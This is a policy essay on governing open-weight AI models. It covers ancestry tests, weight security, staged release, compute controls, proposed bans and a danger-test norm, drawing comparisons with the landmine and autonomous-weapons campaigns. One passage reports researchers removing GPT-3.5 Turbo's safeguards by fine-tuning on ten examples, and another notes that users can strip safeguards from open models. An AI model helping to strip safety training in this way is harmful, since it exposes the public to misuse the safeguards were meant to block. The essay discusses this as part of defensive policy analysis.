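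Ancestry tests can also help settle disputes over unlicensed copies. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE closely resembled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. On a measure of how the weights vary from layer to layer, the two had a correlation of 0.927, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied copying, and the group's analysis disappeared from the internet. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025), which fixes its threshold for a match in advance instead of adjusting it to known cases, still listed Pangu's origin as unclear. Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could repeat the calculations.

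Ownership can be hard to follow even when nobody is hiding anything. More than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have no listed parent, according to research that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that licences tend to become more permissive as users adapt models, so a restriction on the original may be missing from its descendants' licences. Merged models have several parents. For these, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that returns a group of likely ancestors, with a stated level of confidence that none is missing. The method worked on a benchmark of 455 models.

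These records may be most valuable for warnings. If researchers find a hidden fault in a popular model, people who use its descendants need to know, and many of them cannot tell from their model's name that it is a descendant. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using their test for this purpose. The warning would work much like a car recall, except that the developer could not make anyone install the repair. Most users would want the information, so they would have no reason to hide their model's ancestry.

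### Guarding weights before release

Cambodia could destroy its portable missiles while the army still held them, but nobody could find all of Libya's after they had left the depots. Nobody can recall published weights, so any rule that works like stockpile management must take effect before publication.

If someone stole a closed model's weights and posted them, the result would be the same as if the developer had published them. Even a thief who kept the weights private could study them to build a competing model, as Just Security points out.

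Inventories are much less useful for weights than for missiles, because a thief can copy weights without removing the original. The developer must instead monitor who opens the files and how much data leaves its network.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Security level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
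|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and encrypting them even while the model is running. It expected companies to need government help to reach the highest security level. Developers can also limit how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, a thief would need more than four and a half days to remove a 500-gigabyte model, which gives guards time to notice, but less than an hour to remove a 4-gigabyte model.

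Securing model weights keeps them private only as long as the developer wants them to be. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). During those eleven days, the company could still have withheld the model if a test had revealed a serious danger. Good security would have stopped a thief from releasing the weights early, but it would not have affected Moonshot's decision to publish them.

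### Staged access

A developer can widen access to a model in stages instead of keeping it entirely to itself or giving it to everyone at once. It would move to the next stage only if tests and experience at the current one gave it confidence.

| Stage | What users receive | What the developer can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Answers, with safeguards | Monitor, refuse or switch off |
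| Service for vetted users | Answers, with fewer safeguards | Monitor them and withdraw access |
| Weights for vetted institutions | A full copy, under contract | Sue, and perhaps trace a leak |
| Publication | A full copy, for anyone | Publish a safer version and hope people use it |

Özcan and colleagues recommend this kind of approach, with openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. They suggest that government AI safety institutes set the risk thresholds and that developers present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a release would be acceptably safe.

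The largest loss of control comes when vetted institutions receive the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama models to researchers who applied for access, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights publicly online. A missile buyer can also break a promise not to pass missiles on, but it can give away only the missiles it has, while one dishonest researcher among thousands can make the weights available worldwide.

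The alternative is to let researchers study the model in depth on the developer's own machines. This keeps the weights in one place, but the company whose product the researchers are examining can watch their work or end their access. A developer could reduce this problem by promising access for a fixed period and letting an outside body select the researchers.

Staged access also does little if a competitor skips the stages. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which Anthropic warned that its closed Opus 4 might help people make biological or other unconventional weapons. Within weeks, DeepSeek published an update of its R1 model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to test for this danger. There is also no standard for how long a developer should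 wait at each stage, and commercial pressure favours moving quickly.

### Is compute the ammunition of AI?

Controls on ammunition can weaken an armed group that already has rifles. Someone who has downloaded a model likewise needs a computer to run it, so governments could try to control the hardware. Kembery (2024) explains in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that this approach is appealing because advanced chips are physical objects that officials can detect and count, few companies make them, and a seller can refuse to supply a buyer.

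How far this control reaches depends largely on the size of the model. Compressed models commonly use 4 bits, or half a byte, for each parameter, which is another name for a weight:

- A model with 1 trillion parameters needs 1,000 billion × 0.5 bytes, or about 500 gigabytes.
- A model with 8 billion parameters needs 8 billion × 0.5 bytes, or about 4 gigabytes.

Real files are somewhat larger, because some of the weights keep more precision. A compressed version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model that Bin Adil and Aamir examined took up 4.4 gigabytes. Running a model also takes some working memory, but an ordinary laptop can still run the 8-billion-parameter model, and no government could control every laptop. The trillion-parameter model would need at least seven of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Controls on the sale and rental of such chips could therefore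 limit who runs the larger model at a useful speed, but would not affect the smaller one.

Even with large models, a patient user can partly get around the limit by keeping the weights in ordinary server memory, which is cheaper, and accepting slow answers. That may be enough to get advice on a weapon, though not to run thousands of cyberattacks at once.

The compute needed to train a language model to a given level has also been falling. Kembery cites an estimate that it was halving every 8.4 months, though the true figure could be between about 5 and 13 months. At the central rate, the requirement falls to a tenth in a little over two years. A model that takes little compute to train is not always small enough to run on a laptop. But developers have also become better at making small models capable, so hardware controls on any particular dangerous ability are likely to weaken with time.

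Chips also differ from cartridges in that they can be reused. A data centre that can no longer buy chips can keep using the ones it has for years, as fighters do with old rifles.

Rented computing time is closer to ammunition, because a customer must keep buying it. A cloud company can cut off the supply the same day. Hugging Face, for example, could have cut off the LameHug malware, which relied on its service. This gives governments some power over users who cannot afford their own chips, but only if the cloud company knows what those users are running.

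In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large models. The rule never took effect, and it would have missed most users of open models anyway, because running a downloaded model takes far less computing than training one. To identify those users, a cloud company would have to inspect its customers' files or their models' outputs, and customers such as banks and hospitals rent computers on the understanding that nobody does this.

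Hardware controls can also hurt the country that imposes them. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* observes that many users of Chinese open models are Western companies running them on American chips. A rule that stopped American cloud providers from running a Chinese model would affect those companies first.

### Can a ban work through hosts and clouds?

MacCarthy's August 2026 proposal to ban open models that fail a safety review depends on companies that American law can reach. Most users get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers. He compared the objection that only bad actors would still have the models to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He wrote that governments have banned guns anyway and public safety has improved greatly, and that a ban on dangerous models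 would similarly drive them underground, where ordinary companies and users would not want to go.

MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng for the opposing view. Peng says published weights "are shared globally in minutes", so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the model anyway. Just Security likewise expects export controls on open models to be "porous and ineffective" and prefers to match the form of release to each model's risk.

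The comparison with guns supports MacCarthy's argument less than he suggests. A gun ban reduces the number of guns because police can seize them and factories stop supplying the market, whereas a ban on a model leaves every existing copy working and able to be copied again. He also mentions laws against copyright infringement and sexual images of children, which are better comparisons because they deal with files. Hosts look for known abuse images by matching files against databases of hashes. They could look for exact copies of a banned model the same way, but identifying altered copies would require the ancestry tests, which produce false matches.

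MacCarthy also overestimates how much bad actors depend on the large companies. People can exchange weights directly, as they did with Meta's first Llama models, and run a small model at home. His argument is much stronger for a model that needs 500 gigabytes of memory. Someone can download it within hours but must then find the hardware to run it. A criminal may have to rent that hardware from a company that could lose its business for supplying him.

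Peng's objection is weaker before a model is published. MacCarthy wants to require all models, foreign and domestic, to comply with American safety rules before they can enter the US market. Like the EU's fines, the threat of losing American customers might stop a developer from publishing a model, which would leave nothing to copy. That threat would matter to Alibaba, which sells cloud services abroad, but less to a developer that earns its money in China or mainly wants to gain users.

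The two sides are also partly arguing about different users. A ban would probably keep a dangerous model out of most American companies' products, and away from many people who would misuse it only if it were easy to find. It would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service. Criminals between these extremes would find large models more expensive to run, but could still run them. Whether a ban is worth the loss to researchers and small firms depends on how dangerous the particular model is, so a ban on a model that has failed a serious test is easier to defend than a ban on open weights in general.

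American bans do not cover foreign hosts. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the American order against Anthropic in June 2026. Z.ai published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them, and advertised that any company could download the model and run it on its own hardware. Z.ai must have built the model long before the order, but the timing helped its sales pitch. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if they act at the right chokepoints. But Washington may have no chokepoint it can reach when the weights are on a Chinese server and a customer runs them on Chinese chips. MacCarthy acknowledges this gap and proposes seeking international cooperation, above all with China.

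## Building a norm on AI without the United States and China

The landmine campaign got its treaty by leaving a forum where any government could block one. For more than a decade, campaigners have sought a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Publishing model weights is a different problem, but the autonomous weapons campaign shows what happens when the states that most need to accept a rule on AI do not want one.

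### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Organised efforts to control robotic weapons began in 2009 with a committee for robot arms control, as Chesterman recounts in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026). In 2013 a UN human rights expert called for a moratorium on these weapons, and a group of organisations including Human Rights Watch, a founder of the landmine campaign, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign calls for a treaty that keeps people in control of the use of force.

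Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that the mine ban's supporters had left. Many governments now favour a two-tier treaty. Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute explains that it would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, for example by limiting what they may attack, over what area and for how long.

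The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so supporters have also gone to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The figures below come from Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

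| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Full assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Full assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

In October 2026, 163 states supported another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Support has stayed level while the opposition has changed. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists China, India, Israel and Ukraine among those that abstained, along with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which would soon leave the mine ban. The United States neither opposed nor abstained that year, but a year later it voted against, as did Israel, while China abstained again.

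The votes overstate support for a treaty, because the resolutions asked for little. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) called on the convention's members to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", which does not commit them to negotiate. Midway through the convention's November 2026 conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

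### The November 2026 conference

*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining autonomous weapons, and describes the agreement as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Ten weeks later the convention's members met in Geneva for their five-yearly review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations, and a clear majority at first backed a plan for a binding protocol by 2028.

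*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that plan shrank. By Thursday evening, delegations had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". During Friday night, the majority gave up its demand for a binding protocol. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to negotiate an agreement that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three both were gone, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

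The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that wants one, blames both Russia and the United States. But the specific objections he reports from the last night are all Russian, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says that advocacy groups blamed mainly Russia. The United States also wanted fewer restrictions, but under the consensus rule one country's refusal was enough to block an agreement.

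### Why has nobody left to write a treaty?

About twice as many states now want binding rules on autonomous weapons as took part in Canada's 1996 conference on mines, which had 50 participants. Natalie Nunn, in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), argues that consensus can limit what governments achieve and that a breakaway forum may be necessary. Løvold also concludes that willing states must go elsewhere. But by the end of the conference, no government had followed Canada's 1996 example by setting a date for signing a treaty.

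The main reason is probably that armies want these weapons. Bruun observes that the convention's outright bans mostly cover weapons that states had shown no military interest in, such as blinding lasers. The war in Ukraine has made autonomy more attractive, partly because a drone that can find its own target keeps working when jamming cuts its radio link. Chesterman notes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons out of sympathy for its cause. European governments might otherwise lead a breakaway, but doing so would mean asking Ukraine to give up something it needs.

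A treaty among the willing would also include few of the main producers. Producers such as Britain and France joined the mine ban, but none of the seven sponsors is a leading developer of military AI. Members could not prove their good faith by destroying stockpiles, because an army can often add autonomy to a drone it already owns by changing the software. Nunn argues that clearance teams can map and remove a minefield, but there is no comparable way to remove targeting software once it has spread through armies and arms markets.

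The talks give governments a reason to stay, because each meeting produces enough progress to make leaving look premature. The 2028 date will probably have the same effect. A government that wants Russia and the United States in any agreement loses little by waiting two more years, but the delay may set the campaign back a lot if armies come to depend on the weapons in the meantime. The General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after three states had blocked consensus. The willing states could do the same here and have so far chosen not to, so the veto alone does not explain the lack of a treaty.

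### Which models would fail a danger test?

A norm on open models could be narrower than a treaty on autonomous weapons. One version would bar anyone from publishing the weights of a model that fails an agreed danger test. It would leave most open models unaffected and would apply just before release, the last point at which withholding a model makes a difference. Its prospects depend partly on how many of the mine ban's advantages it shares, beginning with a clear definition.

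A mine either goes off when a person touches it or does not, but a danger test for an AI model produces a score, and somebody has to decide which score is too high. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on the practical know-how and troubleshooting involved in dangerous biological work. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. If governments had set the limit a little below expert level, several open models might already have exceeded it.

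Another approach is to measure marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies pose. OpenAI reasoned partly in this way when it decided to publish. But small additions accumulate. If the rule allowed any model that scored no more than 2 points above the best existing open model, ten releases in a row could each pass and together raise the best open model's score by 20 points. The norm would therefore also need a fixed ceiling, and governments would have to agree on it before open models reached it.

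The category of models that the norm covers does not have to be perfect. Bruun points out that past bans have rested on a weapon's function, effects or use as well as on its physical description, but Nunn warns against definitions that depend on purpose. The convention's rules on incendiary weapons cover those "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and states have long argued about munitions that burn people as a side effect. A norm that covered only models designed for harm would have the same loophole, because every developer will say that it built its model for lawful work. A better criterion is the model's capabilities in a test. The testers would have to remove its safeguards first, since users can, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as unclear how effective any safeguard for open models will be.

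The norm's weak point is still its lack of clarity. Governments could begin with a case that few would dispute, such as a model that enables a novice to make a known pandemic virus. Proving that a model can do this would take slow, expensive trials in which novices attempt harmless versions of the laboratory work, because a good score on written questions is not enough.

### Visible victims

Mine victims persuaded people because anyone could see what the weapon had done. An attack carried out with help from an AI model may leave no sign of which model the attacker used. The clearest victims of open models so far are the children in sexual images that offenders make with these models, but a test for whether a model helps with hacking or biological weapons would not flag an image generator. Campaigners could widen the test to cover such images, but they would then have to persuade many more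 developers, because image generators cost far less to train than leading language models.

Chesterman argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations and the UN each followed a world war, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If he is right, the norm may have to wait for a disaster. By then the model responsible would be on thousands of computers, and a norm could apply only to its successors. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in June 2026, wanted the United States and China to act before open models have a "Chernobyl Moment".

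Governments have sometimes moved sooner. They banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely, and Chesterman himself mentions the swift agreement to protect the ozone layer. But blinding lasers had little military value, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Access to a closed model through a service can substitute for an open model, but many people use open models because they do not want to depend on such a service.

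### What other governments would give up

Most states that joined the mine ban gave up a weapon they hardly needed, but open models are most valuable to countries that cannot build their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips used for AI. The United States and China together had 49 cloud regions with such chips, nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. For a government elsewhere, the alternative to an open model is often a foreign company that can cut off service, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

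Many of these governments have had little say in AI rules. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that the G7 countries belonged to all seven of the most important international initiatives on AI governance, while a hundred states belonged to none. Those hundred could see a limit on free models as rich countries protecting their lead. Even a mild text divides governments. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in discussing civilian AI. The vote was only 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and followed objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

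The norm would restrict poorer countries less than a ban on open weights would, since their schools, clinics and ministries seldom need a model near the limit. These countries also have reason to support it because they would suffer badly in an engineered epidemic. But dangerous abilities are often useful too. A model that finds software flaws helps a small country's defenders as well as its attackers, so withholding the weights would deprive the defenders of a useful tool. These governments would have more reason to support the norm if its sponsors gave them supervised access to the withheld models and helped to pay for it.

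### Publication is hard to hide

Breaches of this norm would be easier to attribute than mine-laying, because a developer that publishes a model normally announces it and wants the credit. Loke and Casper add that researchers anywhere can then inspect and test the weights. The United States and China could check each other's open models without trusting each other or visiting a site.

Checking an open model after its release comes too late to prevent a breach of the norm. Outsiders can name the developer but cannot undo the release, so attribution deters only developers who fear the consequences. Testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation, as it does with a closed model.

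Responsibility is less clear when someone other than the developer makes a model dangerous. Loke and Casper report that researchers have found that people with limited budgets could improve open models for harmful biological or cyber uses. If a model passes the agreed test and a stranger's fine-tuned version later fails it, it is hard to say that the original developer broke the norm. The test would have to include a serious attempt at such fine-tuning, and even then the testers might miss a method that someone else finds.

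### The likely holdouts are the main suppliers

The mine ban probably restrained sellers in countries that had not joined by taking away most of their customers. A norm on open AI models would lack that leverage because users can get the models without buying them, and the likely holdouts, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading developers. Loke and Casper report that 41 per cent of the models people download from Hugging Face come from Chinese companies, although China blocks the site.

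A single defection also does more damage with open models than with landmines. If 49 out of 50 mine exporters stop selling, the last one cannot quickly replace them, and some buyers go without. But if one developer out of 50 publishes a dangerous model, anyone in the world can have it, even if the other 49 withhold theirs, so the norm would have to hold for every capable developer.

The small number of leading AI companies makes a norm easier to build. Chesterman observes that a few companies make many of the most important decisions about advanced AI, including when to release it. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that these release decisions can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Perhaps ten or fifteen companies could publish a leading model today, whereas more than 50 states have made landmines. A company can also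 change its policy without a vote in parliament, and its employees, investors and customers may press it to do so.

On the other hand, each company in a small group has a lot to gain by publishing a model while its rivals hold back, because it would attract the users. Chinese developers also rely on open releases to compete with richer American companies. The companies could promise to withhold dangerous models if the others do too, but each would want assurance that someone would enforce the promise. For most of the leading open developers, only the Chinese government could do that, so an agreement among companies would still depend on a government that is likely to hold out. The group will also grow as the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls.

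### What the companies want

In July 2026, as Washington debated restrictions on Chinese models, an industry letter supported open weights. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that both companies opposed blanket bans and urged regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because people run them on its chips, but the case for openness does not depend on that interest. Researchers can study an open model closely, and small firms can adapt it without relying on one supplier.

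Anthropic, by contrast, sells closed models that compete with the free ones. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities are a public good" and that the company had never called for a ban. He wanted mandatory safety testing of sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed, controls on chip exports, and action against large-scale distillation. The last two would mainly hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The testing requirement is harder to dismiss as self-interest because it would also apply to Anthropic, although a rich company can afford the tests more easily than a start-up.

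If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add safeguards and try again. Users of an open model can remove safeguards, so the only dependable response to a failed test is to withhold the weights. Amodei's position therefore implies something close to the proposed norm. Companies that object only to blanket bans could accept the norm too, but they would want to know who sets the test, since a government could set the limit low enough to exclude foreign rivals.

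### Does restriction move the danger elsewhere?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks the debate is about the wrong question. He argues that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to informal copies, smuggled chips and providers outside Western regulation, where fewer people can watch what they do. As evidence, he cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

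Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but they concern chips and workplace rules, not a developer's decision to withhold a model. If nobody publishes or steals the weights, users have no copy to run secretly. Displacement is therefore a strong objection to banning a model that people have already downloaded, but a weaker one to a norm that applies before release. Even under such a norm, some users would switch to a rival's model, perhaps from a developer that tests less carefully.

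Gomes also points out that closed models can lose their safeguards. In 2024 researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. This weakens the claim that closed models are safe, though OpenAI could at least change or withdraw the service once it learned of the attack.

His alternative is to leave the weights open and control the hardware. Chips would record or limit what they compute, and an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's would oversee the system. Such chips could let people use open models widely while making large-scale misuse harder to hide. They would not affect the millions of ordinary computers that can run small models, and replacing the advanced chips already in data centres would take years. The chips could also let governments monitor lawful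 computing. Above all, the plan would not work without the two likely holdouts: the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips, and China, which is developing its own.

### Could Washington and Beijing agree?

At a summit in Beijing in 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi showed interest in working together on AI. American media reported that the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was among the AI topics on the agenda. Loke and Casper propose starting with a technical working group that would compare concerns and methods. The group could then develop shared standards for high-risk open models and, eventually, limits that neither country's developers should cross. A Chinese institute with government ties has already examined 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks, and the US government's testing centre has evaluated DeepSeek's models.

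The 2003 rules on shoulder-fired missiles are an encouraging precedent because the United States and Russia, which both had airliners to protect, accepted them. The United States and China similarly have banks, power grids and large populations that an anonymous attacker could harm. An agreement between them would cover most of the important developers.

Open models are much more important to China than portable missiles were to Russia, though. Chinese officials see them as a way to modernise industry and soften the effect of American chip controls. Trust has not improved since the summit. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 through distillation, and in November the United States tightened Chinese companies' access to computing power abroad. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that an American safety standard was another trade restriction, and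 Loke and Casper warn that both sides may be tempted to use standards in this way. The best protection against this would be a test that each side's scientists can run themselves on any published model.

### Resilience

Governments can also make attacks less harmful, regardless of who publishes open models. They can fix software flaws, require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and prepare to detect outbreaks and produce vaccines quickly. These measures do not need the consent of any developer or foreign government. They also help against misuse of closed models, state hackers and natural epidemics. The Trump administration adopted part of this approach on 2 June 2026, when it ordered agencies to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The same executive order set up voluntary model testing.

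The case for resilience is strongest in cybersecurity. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimated, defenders can use closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download an equally capable open model. But a fix protects only those who install it, and hospitals, water companies and poorer governments often take longer than seven months to do so. Biological defences are slower still, because even an emergency vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

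Advocates of resilience are right that denial will eventually fail for most abilities, since training gets cheaper and somebody will publish. Delay is still useful because it gives defenders extra months to prepare. But a government with no influence over the leading developers is likely to achieve more by spending its money on resilience than on a norm those developers ignore.

### What willing states could do alone

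Changing procurement rules would be the quickest step, since a government can do it without negotiating with anyone. Willing states could refuse to do business with any developer that publishes a model after it has failed the test. The refusal would have to cover the developer's cloud services and other products, because the model is free and refusing it alone would not lose the developer a sale. This might worry Alibaba or Mistral, but not a start-up without government customers, and private users could still download the model.

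Rules on market access would affect more developers. The European Union already requires developers to test models that it considers to pose systemic risk. It could also ban the open release in its market of any model that fails, and other states could accept the same test so that developers need to take it only once. A developer that earns nothing in those countries could still publish its model, and people there could download it from abroad. Without the European Union, a coalition's market might be too small for developers to care about losing access to it.

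Willing states could also require hosts and cloud companies on their territory to remove failed models. Like the American ban that MacCarthy proposes, this requirement would miss small models on home computers and many altered copies. The largest cloud companies are American or Chinese and could serve many customers from data centres outside the coalition.

All three measures need a trusted test result, which willing states could produce together. Testers of an open model would have better evidence than Landmine Monitor's researchers have on states outside the Mine Ban Treaty, because they could examine the complete weights. Several governments' institutes could divide the work and publish results soon after each major release, wherever the developer is based, while keeping dangerous details secret. Small states could rely on these results without building laboratories, and defenders would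 learn what attackers could now do. Shared testing could not stop the first release of a dangerous model unless the developer submitted it beforehand. Some developers might do so, because a good result from a respected foreign institute would reassure customers abroad, but a developer that expected its model to fail would have little reason to submit it.
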